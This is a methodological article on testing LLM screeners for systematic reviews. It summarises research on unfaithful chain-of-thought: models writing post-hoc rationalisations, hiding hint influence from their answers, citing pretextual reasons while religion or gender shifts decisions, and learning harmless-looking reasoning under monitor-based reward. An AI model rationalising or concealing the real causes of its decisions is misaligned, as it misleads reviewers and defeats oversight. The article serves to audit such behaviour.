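Behrouzian and colleagues then tried a less strict procedure with GPT-5.1. The model judged every record on all four criteria and could answer "unclear". Each "yes" scored 2 points, each "unclear" 1 and each "no" 0, for a total between 0 and 8, and they kept a record if its total reached a cut-off. For each wording, they chose a cut-off that gave a recall of at least 0.90 on one set of 1,000 records and applied it to another set. The last column below is calculated from the recall and precision they report.

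| Wording | Cut-off | Recall with forced answers | Recall with scores | Precision with scores | Records kept of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 6 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.46 | about 104 |
| Negated condition | 6 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.45 | about 96 |
| Double negation | 6 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.47 | about 105 |
| Opposite condition | 5 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.07 | about 690 |
| Negated verb | 5 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.08 | about 630 |

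For the affirmative wording, this is a large improvement for little extra reading. The number of lost trials fell from 14 to 2, while the number of records to read rose from 67 to about 104. The precision may be an underestimate, because none of the four criteria specifies the treatment. A trial of some other gum treatment could meet all four and still count as an error.

The last two wordings reached a similar recall only because the model kept about two thirds of all the records. Their average precision, which measures how well the scores rank relevant records above irrelevant ones, was 0.059 and 0.065, compared with about 0.05 for a random order. The clash in the prompt could also explain this. The new prompt defined "yes" as satisfying the criterion, so a model that took "exclude if follow-up is less than one month" literally would give a trial 2 points for being too short. The underlying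 answers still differed greatly between wordings, even though scoring made their recall similar.

The scores also let a "yes" on one criterion make up for a "no" on another. Behrouzian and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 4 for teams that have no labelled records, because a record with "unclear" on all four criteria scores exactly 4. Any record without a "no" will therefore pass. But two "yes" and two "no" answers also add up to 4, so a non-randomised study in children could pass if it met the follow-up and diagnosis criteria. Of the 81 ways to answer four criteria with three labels, 50 score at least 4, and 34 of those contain at least one "no". The next table compares the two cut-offs with the three-valued formula that keeps undetermined records.

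| Answers | Score | Cut-off 4 | Cut-off 6 | Three-valued formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four unclear | 4 | keep | exclude | keep |
| One yes, three unclear | 5 | keep | exclude | keep |
| Two yes, two unclear | 6 | keep | keep | keep |
| Two yes, two no | 4 | keep | exclude | exclude |
| Three yes, one no | 6 | keep | keep | exclude |

A cut-off of 6 admits a record that plainly fails one criterion and rejects another that fails none. Admitting a record despite a failed criterion can keep a trial for which the model wrongly answered "no", but all the criteria in this review were compulsory, and a score does not enforce them. A team could apply the three-valued formula first and use the score only to set the reading order for the remaining records.

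The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from allowing "unclear" and how much from tolerating a "no", because both changed at once. Applying the three-valued formula to the same answers would separate the two effects, since it allows "unclear" but does not tolerate a "no". Behrouzian and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Their results also do not show that the cut-offs would work on new relevant papers. Each set had a new sample of 950 irrelevant records but the same 50 relevant trials. With the negated condition, the same cut-off kept 45 of these trials in the first set, 41 in the second and 43 in the third. Each request contained a single abstract, so the other records could not have influenced the answers, and the model presumably answered identical requests differently.

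### Testing the reason a model gives

An edited record can also test a rationale. Pres and colleagues describe how to do this with chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer. The tester finds the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning, writes a second prompt that changes those factors, and checks whether the answers differ as the reasoning implies. The pair scores 0 if they do and −1 if they don't. Pres and colleagues argue for a general framework and do not test this method on screening.

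The model excluded the randomised trial in fifteen-year-olds with one week of follow-up, giving the reason "follow-up too short". Extending the follow-up to six months should not change the decision, because the trial still fails IC2. The program therefore has to apply the decision rule to the edited facts to find the expected decision, rather than assume that the trial should now be included. The table compares the formula with two models, one that uses only follow-up and one that uses only age.

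| Participants | Follow-up | Formula | Model that looks only at follow-up | Model that looks only at age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-year-olds | one week | exclude | exclude | exclude |
| Fifteen-year-olds | six months | exclude | include | exclude |
| Adults | one week | exclude | exclude | include |
| Adults | six months | include | include | include |

All three agree on the original record. The third row tests the rationale. If the model includes the trial once the participants are adults, the short follow-up was not enough to exclude it, and the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The second row shows whether the model ignores age. If the model applies both criteria correctly, it will match the formula in every row, which means its rationale was true but left out a second reason.

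This test can confirm the model's rationale even when its decision is wrong. Suppose the team adds "Participants were followed for six months" to the insomnia record that does not mention follow-up, and the model changes its decision from "exclude" to "include". That supports the rationale, but the original exclusion was still a mistake. Experiments that plant hints in a prompt test faithfulness similarly, by changing something the model may not mention.

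Some researchers let the model choose the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model makes a prediction and then must change that prediction by editing the input as little as possible. The study assesses whether the edit reverses the prediction, how close the new text is to the old, and how much the edited words overlap with the evidence people marked. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the model must judge the edited text in a new conversation, because the earlier prediction could otherwise influence the new one. The same precaution applies to edits written by a team.

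### Changing one fact and nothing else

These tests assume that the edit changes exactly one relevant fact, but in an abstract, one fact often appears in several places. To shorten the follow-up from six months to one week, an editor must also change "improvements persisted at six months" in the results. If that sentence stays, the abstract contradicts itself and either decision is defensible. Replacing adults with fifteen-year-olds may require changes to a mean age of 44, a sentence about sick leave and the name of a questionnaire for adults. If the model's decision then changes, any of these edits could be the cause.

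An edit that seems irrelevant can also affect whether a study meets the criteria. Renaming the online programme is harmless unless the new name suggests medication instead of therapy. Changing the number of participants usually doesn't affect any of the five criteria, but if the team changes 200 participants to one, the study can no longer be a randomised trial.

Some failed tests are false alarms caused by bad edits. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers examined 937 failures by hand and judged only about 60% to be genuine faults. Most of the false alarms occurred because it is hard to edit text without changing what the answer should be, and using a language model to make the edits did not remove the problem. The false-alarm rate varied widely between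 relations, so a team should try each kind of edit on a few records before relying on it. Cho and colleagues left the instructions unchanged in every pair, so their figures apply to edited records and not to reworded criteria.

A second model or a person can check each edit before the test. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) examines such a procedure, in which explanations of a model's output guide the edits and a separate step verifies the edits' meaning. For the insomnia review, the checker could answer all five criteria for both versions of the abstract without seeing the screening decision. The team would use the pair only if the intended answer had changed and the other four had not.

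Selecting edits by their effect on the decision would be a mistake. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports that models often fail to produce an edit that reliably changes the label in one attempt, and its method revises the edit repeatedly with feedback. That suits the paper's purposes, which include creating training data. But if a test of a screener revised the abstract until the decision changed, the model would pass every time, which would hide the cases in which it ignored a criterion.

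### Running the same request again

Running a model repeatedly on the same input avoids the problem of editing, but tests only stability. Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran twelve models five times each on 518 papers from two software engineering reviews. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero, but many of the models still gave varying answers. Earlier research attributes this variation to parallel processing and rounding in the hardware. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B.

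The most stable model, Llama 3.3 70B, was not a good screener. On the larger of the two reviews, it classified 66.8% of the papers correctly in every run, but excluding every paper would have scored 67.6%. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on their own review and report perfect agreement across three temperatures on 8,277 records. The model wrongly excluded 3 of the 34 relevant papers, and only 2.69% of the records it kept were relevant. The agreement may also be weak evidence of stability, because according to the methods section the model always chose the most probable next word, which makes temperature irrelevant.

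The first GPT-5.4 run on the gaze review missed 55 of the 316 records known to be relevant. The second run corrected 15 of those errors, or 27%, and repeated the other 40. If the team had kept every record that either run included, it would have found 87.3% of the relevant records instead of 82.6%, but would have had to read 548 records instead of 493.

Figalová and colleagues also varied how many records the model received together, which is not part of any criterion. GPT-5.4 kept 82.6% of the relevant records when it received them in files of about 100, and 66.8% when it received all 1,131 at once. The two sets of decisions agreed on 82.5% of the records, compared with 91.7% for the two runs with identical files. Other things could also have differed, since the researchers used a public web interface, but a team should at least keep the number of records per prompt fixed after testing its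 prompt.

A simple calculation explains why a few repeats miss many unstable decisions. Suppose a model excludes a certain record with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that *n* runs disagree is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the model excludes a record half the time, the chance that repeated runs disagree is 50% with two runs and 94% with five. If it excludes the record nine times out of ten, the chance is 18% with two runs and 41% with five. If the model excludes a relevant record every time, no number of repeats will reveal the error.

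In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o screened 50 randomly chosen records several times. Its decisions stayed the same, but its reasons for exclusion sometimes changed. For example, "not depression" appeared in only some runs. On 73 records that the review had included, one of its 730 decisions was a wrong exclusion. A changed reason is not necessarily an error, because a record that fails two criteria can be correctly excluded for either one.

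### Requests per record

Suppose the insomnia team wants to run every applicable test on a record the model has included. The original decision, a run with reworded criteria and two repeats take four requests. The team also needs six edited abstracts, five that each break one criterion and one with an irrelevant edit. If a model writes each edit, a second model checks it and the screener judges the edited abstract, these take 18 requests, for a total of 22. If the screener uses a separate request for each of the five criteria, each of the ten screening runs takes five requests, and the total rises to 62.

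Few teams will want to do this for tens of thousands of records. A single run with reworded criteria only doubles the number of requests, and it can produce a list of disagreements for the whole search. As with the audit of rationales, the exclusions matter most. Tests with edited abstracts are more useful on a sample, because they measure how the screener responds to each criterion. Editing 100 included records to break each of five criteria takes 1,500 requests. If the model still includes 30 of the 100 trials after their follow-up is changed to one week, the team knows that the model often ignores IC3 and can change the prompt before screening the rest. The team can also keep the checked pairs and run them again whenever the provider updates the model.

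## Reasons written to fit a decision already made

Suppose the screening model receives two randomised trials of online therapy for insomnia in adults. Both trials ended follow-up four weeks after the final session. One abstract reports that the therapy worked, and the other reports no effect. The model includes the first trial, writing that four weeks is about one month, and excludes the second, writing that four weeks falls short of one month. IC3 requires at least one month of follow-up, which the team now counts from the final session, but it does not define a month, so both readings are defensible.

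Each reply passes every check that looks at one reply at a time. The formula returns the decision that follows from the model's answer on IC3, an auditor finds that the reason supports the decision, and a string search finds "four weeks" in the abstract. But if the reported result determined both decisions, neither rationale gives the real cause. The team could catch this only if it had listed both readings of "month" in advance or tested the effect of editing the reported result.

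While a model processes the prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which can favour one decision before the model writes a word. The criteria are also in the prompt, so the model can then write reasons that fit both the criteria and the favoured decision. This can happen even when the reasons come first in the reply.

A model can decide early and still give its real reason. If it recognises at once that a study used mice, excludes the study for that reason and writes "animal study", the rationale is faithful. It would be a rationalisation only if something else had determined the decision.

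In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the correct answer to every worked example had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

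### Reading the answer before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports newer experiments that used linear probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to many examples, that extracts one piece of information from the activations. The experiments covered five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four tasks, each with two possible answers and none involving screening.

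For each task, they recorded the activations at the last position before the reasoning on 500 training questions. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction of *w*, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The table gives the probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned before answering.

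| Task | AUC, lowest to highest of five models | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | +1 point |
| Is the social behaviour acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0 points |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | +9 points |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 | +10 points |

On the first two tasks, the probes predicted nearly every answer before the model reasoned, and the reasoning added little. On the logic task, the model seems to have worked out much of the answer while reasoning. The sport task falls in between. The probes predicted most answers beforehand, but reasoning helped about as much as it did on the logic task.

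A probe might detect something that accompanies the answer without influencing it. To test this, Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of *w* to its activations as it wrote. This changed the answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. In one case, the steered model reversed its answer about a sentence on the footballer Lionel Messi and supported the new answer by writing that Messi is a basketball player.

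The researchers had GPT-5 mini sort the reasoning behind answers that steering had made wrong. Some replies invented a false premise that supported the new answer, others stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow, and some had both faults. In screening, a search for quoted evidence could catch many false premises, and an auditor could catch conclusions that don't follow. All the reasoning in this experiment should have at least one of these faults, because each question had one right answer and steering had produced the other. In the two insomnia trials, however, neither check would find a fault, because "four weeks is about a month" and "four weeks is less than a month" are both true, and each decision follows from its premise.

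Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have come from changing the answer directly rather than changing an earlier decision. In a separate test on one reasoning model, which is trained to work through problems at length before answering, probes could predict the answer to some extent, but steering rarely changed it.

Whether an answer is readable in advance also depends on the task. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used harder logic puzzles with five or seven objects. At the end of the prompt, a probe identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, which is about chance. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, little better than the input text alone did. By the end, its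 AUC was 0.98. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It found that the answers to easy recall questions were readable long before the written reasoning revealed them, but that the models showed signs of genuine reasoning on difficult science questions.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model may not yet favour the answer a probe finds, or may abandon it later. By analogy, a screening model may decide obvious exclusions early but still need its written steps to calculate a follow-up period from two dates. The paper's experiments did not test this.

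### Planting the cause of an answer

A probe can predict a model's answer without showing what produced it, so hint experiments add a possible cause and test its effect. A researcher asks the same question with and without a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, ran such experiments on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks that cover general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag marking one option as correct. They call a reply *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option and *aligned* if it would have chosen that option without the hint. They set aside replies that mentioned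 the hint, so the remaining motivated and aligned replies were hard to tell apart by reading.

They compared probes with GPT-5 nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. A probe applied before the reasoning began distinguished motivated from aligned replies about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the full text. A probe applied after the reasoning did better, though only slightly for Llama. When the early probe had to pick out motivated replies from all replies, including those in which the model resisted the hint, its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, well above guessing but too low to settle individual cases. GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

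In one of the models, Qwen, another probe identified which option the expert had suggested at different points in the reasoning on general-knowledge questions. Its accuracy was 99% at the start, fell almost to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and recovered to 95% near the end. The hint was often detectable even when the model had not followed it, so its presence in the activations does not prove that it affected the answer.

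A screening team could rarely use these probes. They require access to the model's activations, which commercial services generally do not provide. They also require training examples with and without each suspected influence, and a team that can write those examples can compare the model's decisions on them directly, without a probe.

### How often reasoning models admit a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints. The experiment used 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science and six kinds of hint, in a total of 41,832 runs. Five of these kinds were in words, and they moved the answer to the hinted option 10,276 times. Young used two automatic methods to assess the reasoning in these cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other first searched for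 telltale phrases and sent only replies without them to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Answers changed | Admitted, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Admitted, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
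| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All five** | **10,276** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

The rate, as measured by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size. The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion, probably because a phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even when the model doesn't acknowledge relying on the opinion. The rate also depends on how the hints are worded. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, with less explicit hints, reported 39%.

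These models write a "thinking" text and then a separate answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt only told the models to select an option, so they had little reason to discuss the hint in their answers. A screening prompt does ask for reasons, so the rate in answers might be higher there. Still, a team that stores only the final rationale may discard the text most likely to contain an admission, so it should keep the thinking text if the provider makes it available.

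Having a model write its reasoning before its answer can weaken a hint's influence, but how much depends on the task. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), the researchers added "I think the answer is X" to questions that an open model, Tulu, otherwise answered correctly. At a late stage of its training, Tulu followed the suggestion on 90% of arithmetic questions when it answered directly and on 1% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 96% to 65%. The researchers searched 109 pieces of reasoning in which Tulu or another open model, OLMo-2, followed the suggestion on a knowledge question, and found none that acknowledged the suggestion. Reasoning first may also offer less protection on criteria such as whether a paper is "mainly" about time pressure, because a model can't check its answer by recomputing it, as it can with a sum.

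If the decision is already in the prompt, for example because a second request asks the model to justify a stored "exclude", a team might tell the model not to let the decision show. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this kind of instruction. They gave a small Qwen model questions with their answers and had it write reasoning that led to each answer. They then measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning, and how much more predictable each next word became when the answer was visible:

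average over all words of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the overlap in words but increased the second measure. The reasoning therefore depended more on the answer even though it looked more independent, perhaps because a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid revealing it. Having the model write an abstract outline first reduced both measures. For screening, a new request that omits the earlier decision would avoid the problem.

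### Influences outside the criteria in CV screening

Hints are artificial, and a screening prompt would not normally contain one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that occur in ordinary applications. In one task, which closely resembles paper screening, seven models released in 2025 (including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4) read a CV and a job description, wrote their reasoning and decided whether to interview the candidate.

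A language model first read a few of the 1,336 inputs and proposed attributes that might affect decisions. For each attribute, a program created two versions of a CV, one with the attribute and one without it, and the screening model judged both. The researchers reported an *unverbalised bias* if the attribute met two conditions:

1. Among the pairs that received different decisions, significantly more favoured one version than the other.
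2. The model cited the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of its replies to those pairs.

Five of the seven models favoured female candidates, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. The shifts were about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also invited Spanish-speaking candidates 4 points more often, although the job description did not mention languages.

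A lending task in the same study shows how the stated reasons change to fit the decision. Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither reply cited religion, and an auditor who read only one of them would find a relevant financial reason and a decision that followed from it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of replies where the decision had changed.

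The method has weaknesses. An edit can change more than one attribute, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for reasons like this. The model used to judge whether a reply cited an attribute matched human judgments in 84% of cases, but it also counted some dismissals of an attribute as citations. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed details, for instance as "irrelevant to financial underwriting", so it had few unverbalised biases by this measure even where its decisions shifted. Arcuschin and colleagues also stress that an unmentioned influence may be legitimate.

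Other hiring studies support the general finding, but the direction of bias varies. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found differences of up to 12% in interview rates after adding realistic details, such as a company's name or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries from CVs with identical work histories, and the estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. The interview decisions were biased in the opposite direction, but the salary study used a different task and mostly different models, and its CVs also used different adjectives for men and women. It did not test whether the models' stated reasons mentioned the influence.

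Prompts for screening papers usually omit author names, but an abstract has other features that the criteria do not cover, such as the reported result or the quality of the English. In the lending task, two Gemma models approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often than informal ones. Irrelevant edits, like the renamed online programme, could reveal similar effects in paper screening.

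### Whether written reasoning explains a decision

Researchers disagree about what follows from these experiments. Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning counts as an explanation only if other tests support it. By their standard, a faithful explanation identifies every important cause of the answer and correctly describes how the causes led to it, but it need not describe every internal computation. They doubt that current models can meet this standard reliably, because a model runs many computations in parallel while its text describes a single sequence of steps. For example, earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

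They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning accurately describing how the model worked. A screening workflow makes the same assumption if it treats a model's stated reason, such as "follow-up too short", as the actual cause of an exclusion.

One reply is that models need the written steps on hard tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by corrupting one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. If the model still reached the correct answer, the written step had not determined it. For Gemma 2 9B, the corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of corruption differed between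 these sets, but the pattern held in a fairer comparison, where changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on difficult arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on school mathematics.

This only partly supports the reply. The written steps matter more on hard tasks, but they can still leave out an influence. For example, a model might need to write out the dates to calculate the follow-up, and then read "one month" strictly because the trial found no effect. Jia and Mu also point out that monitoring reasoning is difficult because the model may ignore what it has written on easy tasks, and on hard tasks it may follow a mistaken step to a wrong answer before anyone can intervene.

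Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint experiments, arguing that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Across three small models and three sets of questions, the usual hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They re-examined those cases with two other tests, one that replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and one that made the model unlearn individual steps. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning passed one of these tests, which means it had some bearing on the answer.

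They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 samples. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped when the hint was a hidden tag or a visual pattern. A screening team normally stores only one rationale per record, and the chance that a single rationale mentions the hint could be much lower than 90%. If every sample had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a 13% chance per sample would be enough to reach about 90% over 16 samples.

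The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that incomplete reasoning can be useful for monitoring. Barez and colleagues cite work in which an agent's reasoning revealed that it was exploiting flaws in its tasks. An admission like this is worth acting on, but the lack of one is little evidence that a model behaved well. They also cite evidence that when developers reward models for reasoning that satisfies a monitor, the models can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. A team should therefore avoid using an auditor's approval to train the screener it audits.

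The screening team needs to know if a trial's result influenced whether the model included it. If the model's explanation omits that influence, it makes little difference for screening whether the explanation is called incomplete or unfaithful.

### When a justification is enough

An auditor might reply that the cause of a decision is irrelevant because the team only wants to apply its criteria correctly. For that, it needs a *justification* (a reason that holds under the criteria), not an *explanation* of what happened inside the model. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar view in medicine. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying from similar cases and then justify it with textbook knowledge, and that justification could still help a doctor verify the diagnosis.

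This works when anyone can check the case and the criteria allow only one answer. Suppose the model excludes a record as an animal study, and the subjects described in the abstract are mice. EC2 rules out animal studies, so the exclusion is correct even if the journal's name triggered it, and an explanation would not change the decision.

The argument fails when the criteria would justify the opposite decision equally well. A trial with four weeks of follow-up meets IC3 under one reading and fails it under the other. A valid justification then shows only that the criteria allow the decision. If the model chooses the reading case by case, it can be strict with some trials and lenient with others and still justify every decision.

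Suppose the insomnia search finds 40 trials that meet every other criterion and followed participants for four weeks. Half report a benefit and half report none.

| Reported result | Trials | Included | Excluded | Decisions without a valid justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| No benefit | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **28** | **12** | **0** |

An auditor could read all 40 rationales and find nothing wrong. But 18 of the 28 included trials, or 64%, report a benefit, compared with 50% of all 40 trials found. The review would make the therapy look better than the evidence warrants. Losing 12 trials at random would also weaken the review, but would not systematically favour the therapy.

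A justification is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. If the model cites short follow-up in 200 rationales, the team may rewrite IC3. But if the trials' reported results actually caused the exclusions, the model may keep excluding the same trials and cite another criterion.

The team can detect selective strictness only by comparing cases. Sorting the 40 decisions by reported result would reveal the pattern above, but trials with and without a benefit may also differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of the result, the team can edit it in each abstract and screen both versions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with CVs. One changed decision is weak evidence, since the model may be unstable. If the decisions differ in 10% of pairs, with 7% favouring the positive result and 3% the negative one, the net shift is 4 percentage points, about the size found in CV screening. The team would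 need roughly 490 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level.

When the team already knows a criterion is ambiguous, it takes less work to reword it so that only one reading is possible. If IC3 requires "at least 28 days" of follow-up, both insomnia trials meet it, and excluding either for short follow-up is clearly wrong, whatever caused it. Terms such as "mainly about" can't be fixed this way, so the team still has to compare decisions that depend on them across many records.

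## Rules for sending a case to mandatory human review

Every check and test produces a list of records that failed it, and the team has to decide which failures require human review. It should write the rule before screening starts, because it will later be tempted to loosen whichever check sends the most records to reviewers. The insomnia team might use the rule below, where "a person decides" means that the record has no decision until a reviewer reads it and makes one.

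| Failure | Model excluded the record | Model included the record |
|---|---|---|
| The decision contradicts the formula | a person decides | note for the full-text reader |
| A required quotation is missing or is not in the abstract | a person decides | note for the full-text reader |
| The reason does not support the decision | a person decides | note for the full-text reader |
| Another run, wording or model gives the opposite decision | a person decides | note for the full-text reader |
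| Low stated confidence or hedging words | read early if time remains | no action |

The columns differ because only included records are certain to be checked again. Low confidence has a weaker effect than the other failures because it does not show that anything in the reply is wrong. Cases that the criteria do not settle also go to a person, along with the criterion that caused the problem.

### Replies the program cannot read

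Sometimes there is no decision to check because the model's reply is empty, cut off or in the wrong format, or because a reply about a batch of records omits one. The program still has to handle these records, and a poorly chosen default can lose papers without anyone noticing.

*Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026) describes software that looks for the word "INCLUDE" in the decision line and treats anything else as an exclusion, so an answer of "unclear" would exclude the record. If the reply has no recognisable structure, the software records an exclusion with medium confidence.

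Delgado-Chaves and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the confusion matrix for Llama 3.1 8B, left unclassified records out of their counts. Madeyski and colleagues object that a real review would send these records back to a person. They recommend counting unclassified records as positives, because they stay in the review until someone reads them.

In three reviews that Syriani and colleagues screened with ChatGPT, between 1.7% and 2.0% of the records first came back with a technical error, and retrying resolved them all. Retrying after a dropped connection does no harm, because the failure has nothing to do with the record. If the reply is still unreadable after one or two attempts, a person should decide.

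### When a second look is worth its cost

A reviewer's time is limited, so the team needs a way to tell which flags justify it. The usual rule compares two costs. If *p* is the probability that a decision is wrong, *C* is the cost of letting that error stand and *k* is the cost of a review, the team should refer the case when

*p* × *C* > *k*

The rule comes from C.K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on machines that recognise printed characters. Such a machine could reject a character instead of classifying it when the character's identity was uncertain. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, in which the machine rejects a case if the expected loss from deciding is at least as large as the loss from rejecting.

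When there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally serious, Chow's rule rejects cases in a band of probabilities centered on 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection has a loss of 0.2 and an error has a loss of 1. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between.

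In screening, the errors are not equally serious, so the band shifts. Suppose that including an irrelevant paper is a loss of 1 unit, missing a relevant paper is a loss of 10, and reading an abstract is a loss of 0.2. Madeyski and colleagues suggest the 10-to-1 ratio between the two errors. Let *q* be the probability that the record is relevant.

| Model's decision | Probability that it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Refer when |
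|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | *q* | 10 | *q* is above 0.02 |
| Include | 1 − *q* | 1 | *q* is below 0.80 |

A person should therefore review an exclusion if it has more than a 2% chance of being wrong, but an inclusion only if that chance exceeds 20%. Kataoka and colleagues build a similar preference for inclusion into their browser tool. Its prompt contains the instruction "when in doubt, include", and reviewers set their own cut-off for the model's probabilities.

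Chow assumed the probabilities were known, which they rarely are. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A screening team can avoid estimating a probability for each record. It only needs to know whether an exclusion's chance of being wrong is above or below 2%, and it can judge this from the error rate it has measured among records that failed the same check.

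Some teams have a fixed number of reviewing hours and no agreed costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of referred cases under a set limit, and proposes separate limits for positives and negatives. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that lowering the threshold for referral reduces errors with diminishing returns, because the most doubtful cases are referred first. Each extra hour of review therefore tends to prevent fewer errors.

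The simple rule also assumes that the reviewer always gets it right. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, drops that assumption for systems that replace a doubtful answer with a new one. Let *e* be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, *r* the share of those that the second attempt corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. If every error costs 1, intervening pays only when

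*e* × *r* − (1 − *e*) × *h* > *k*

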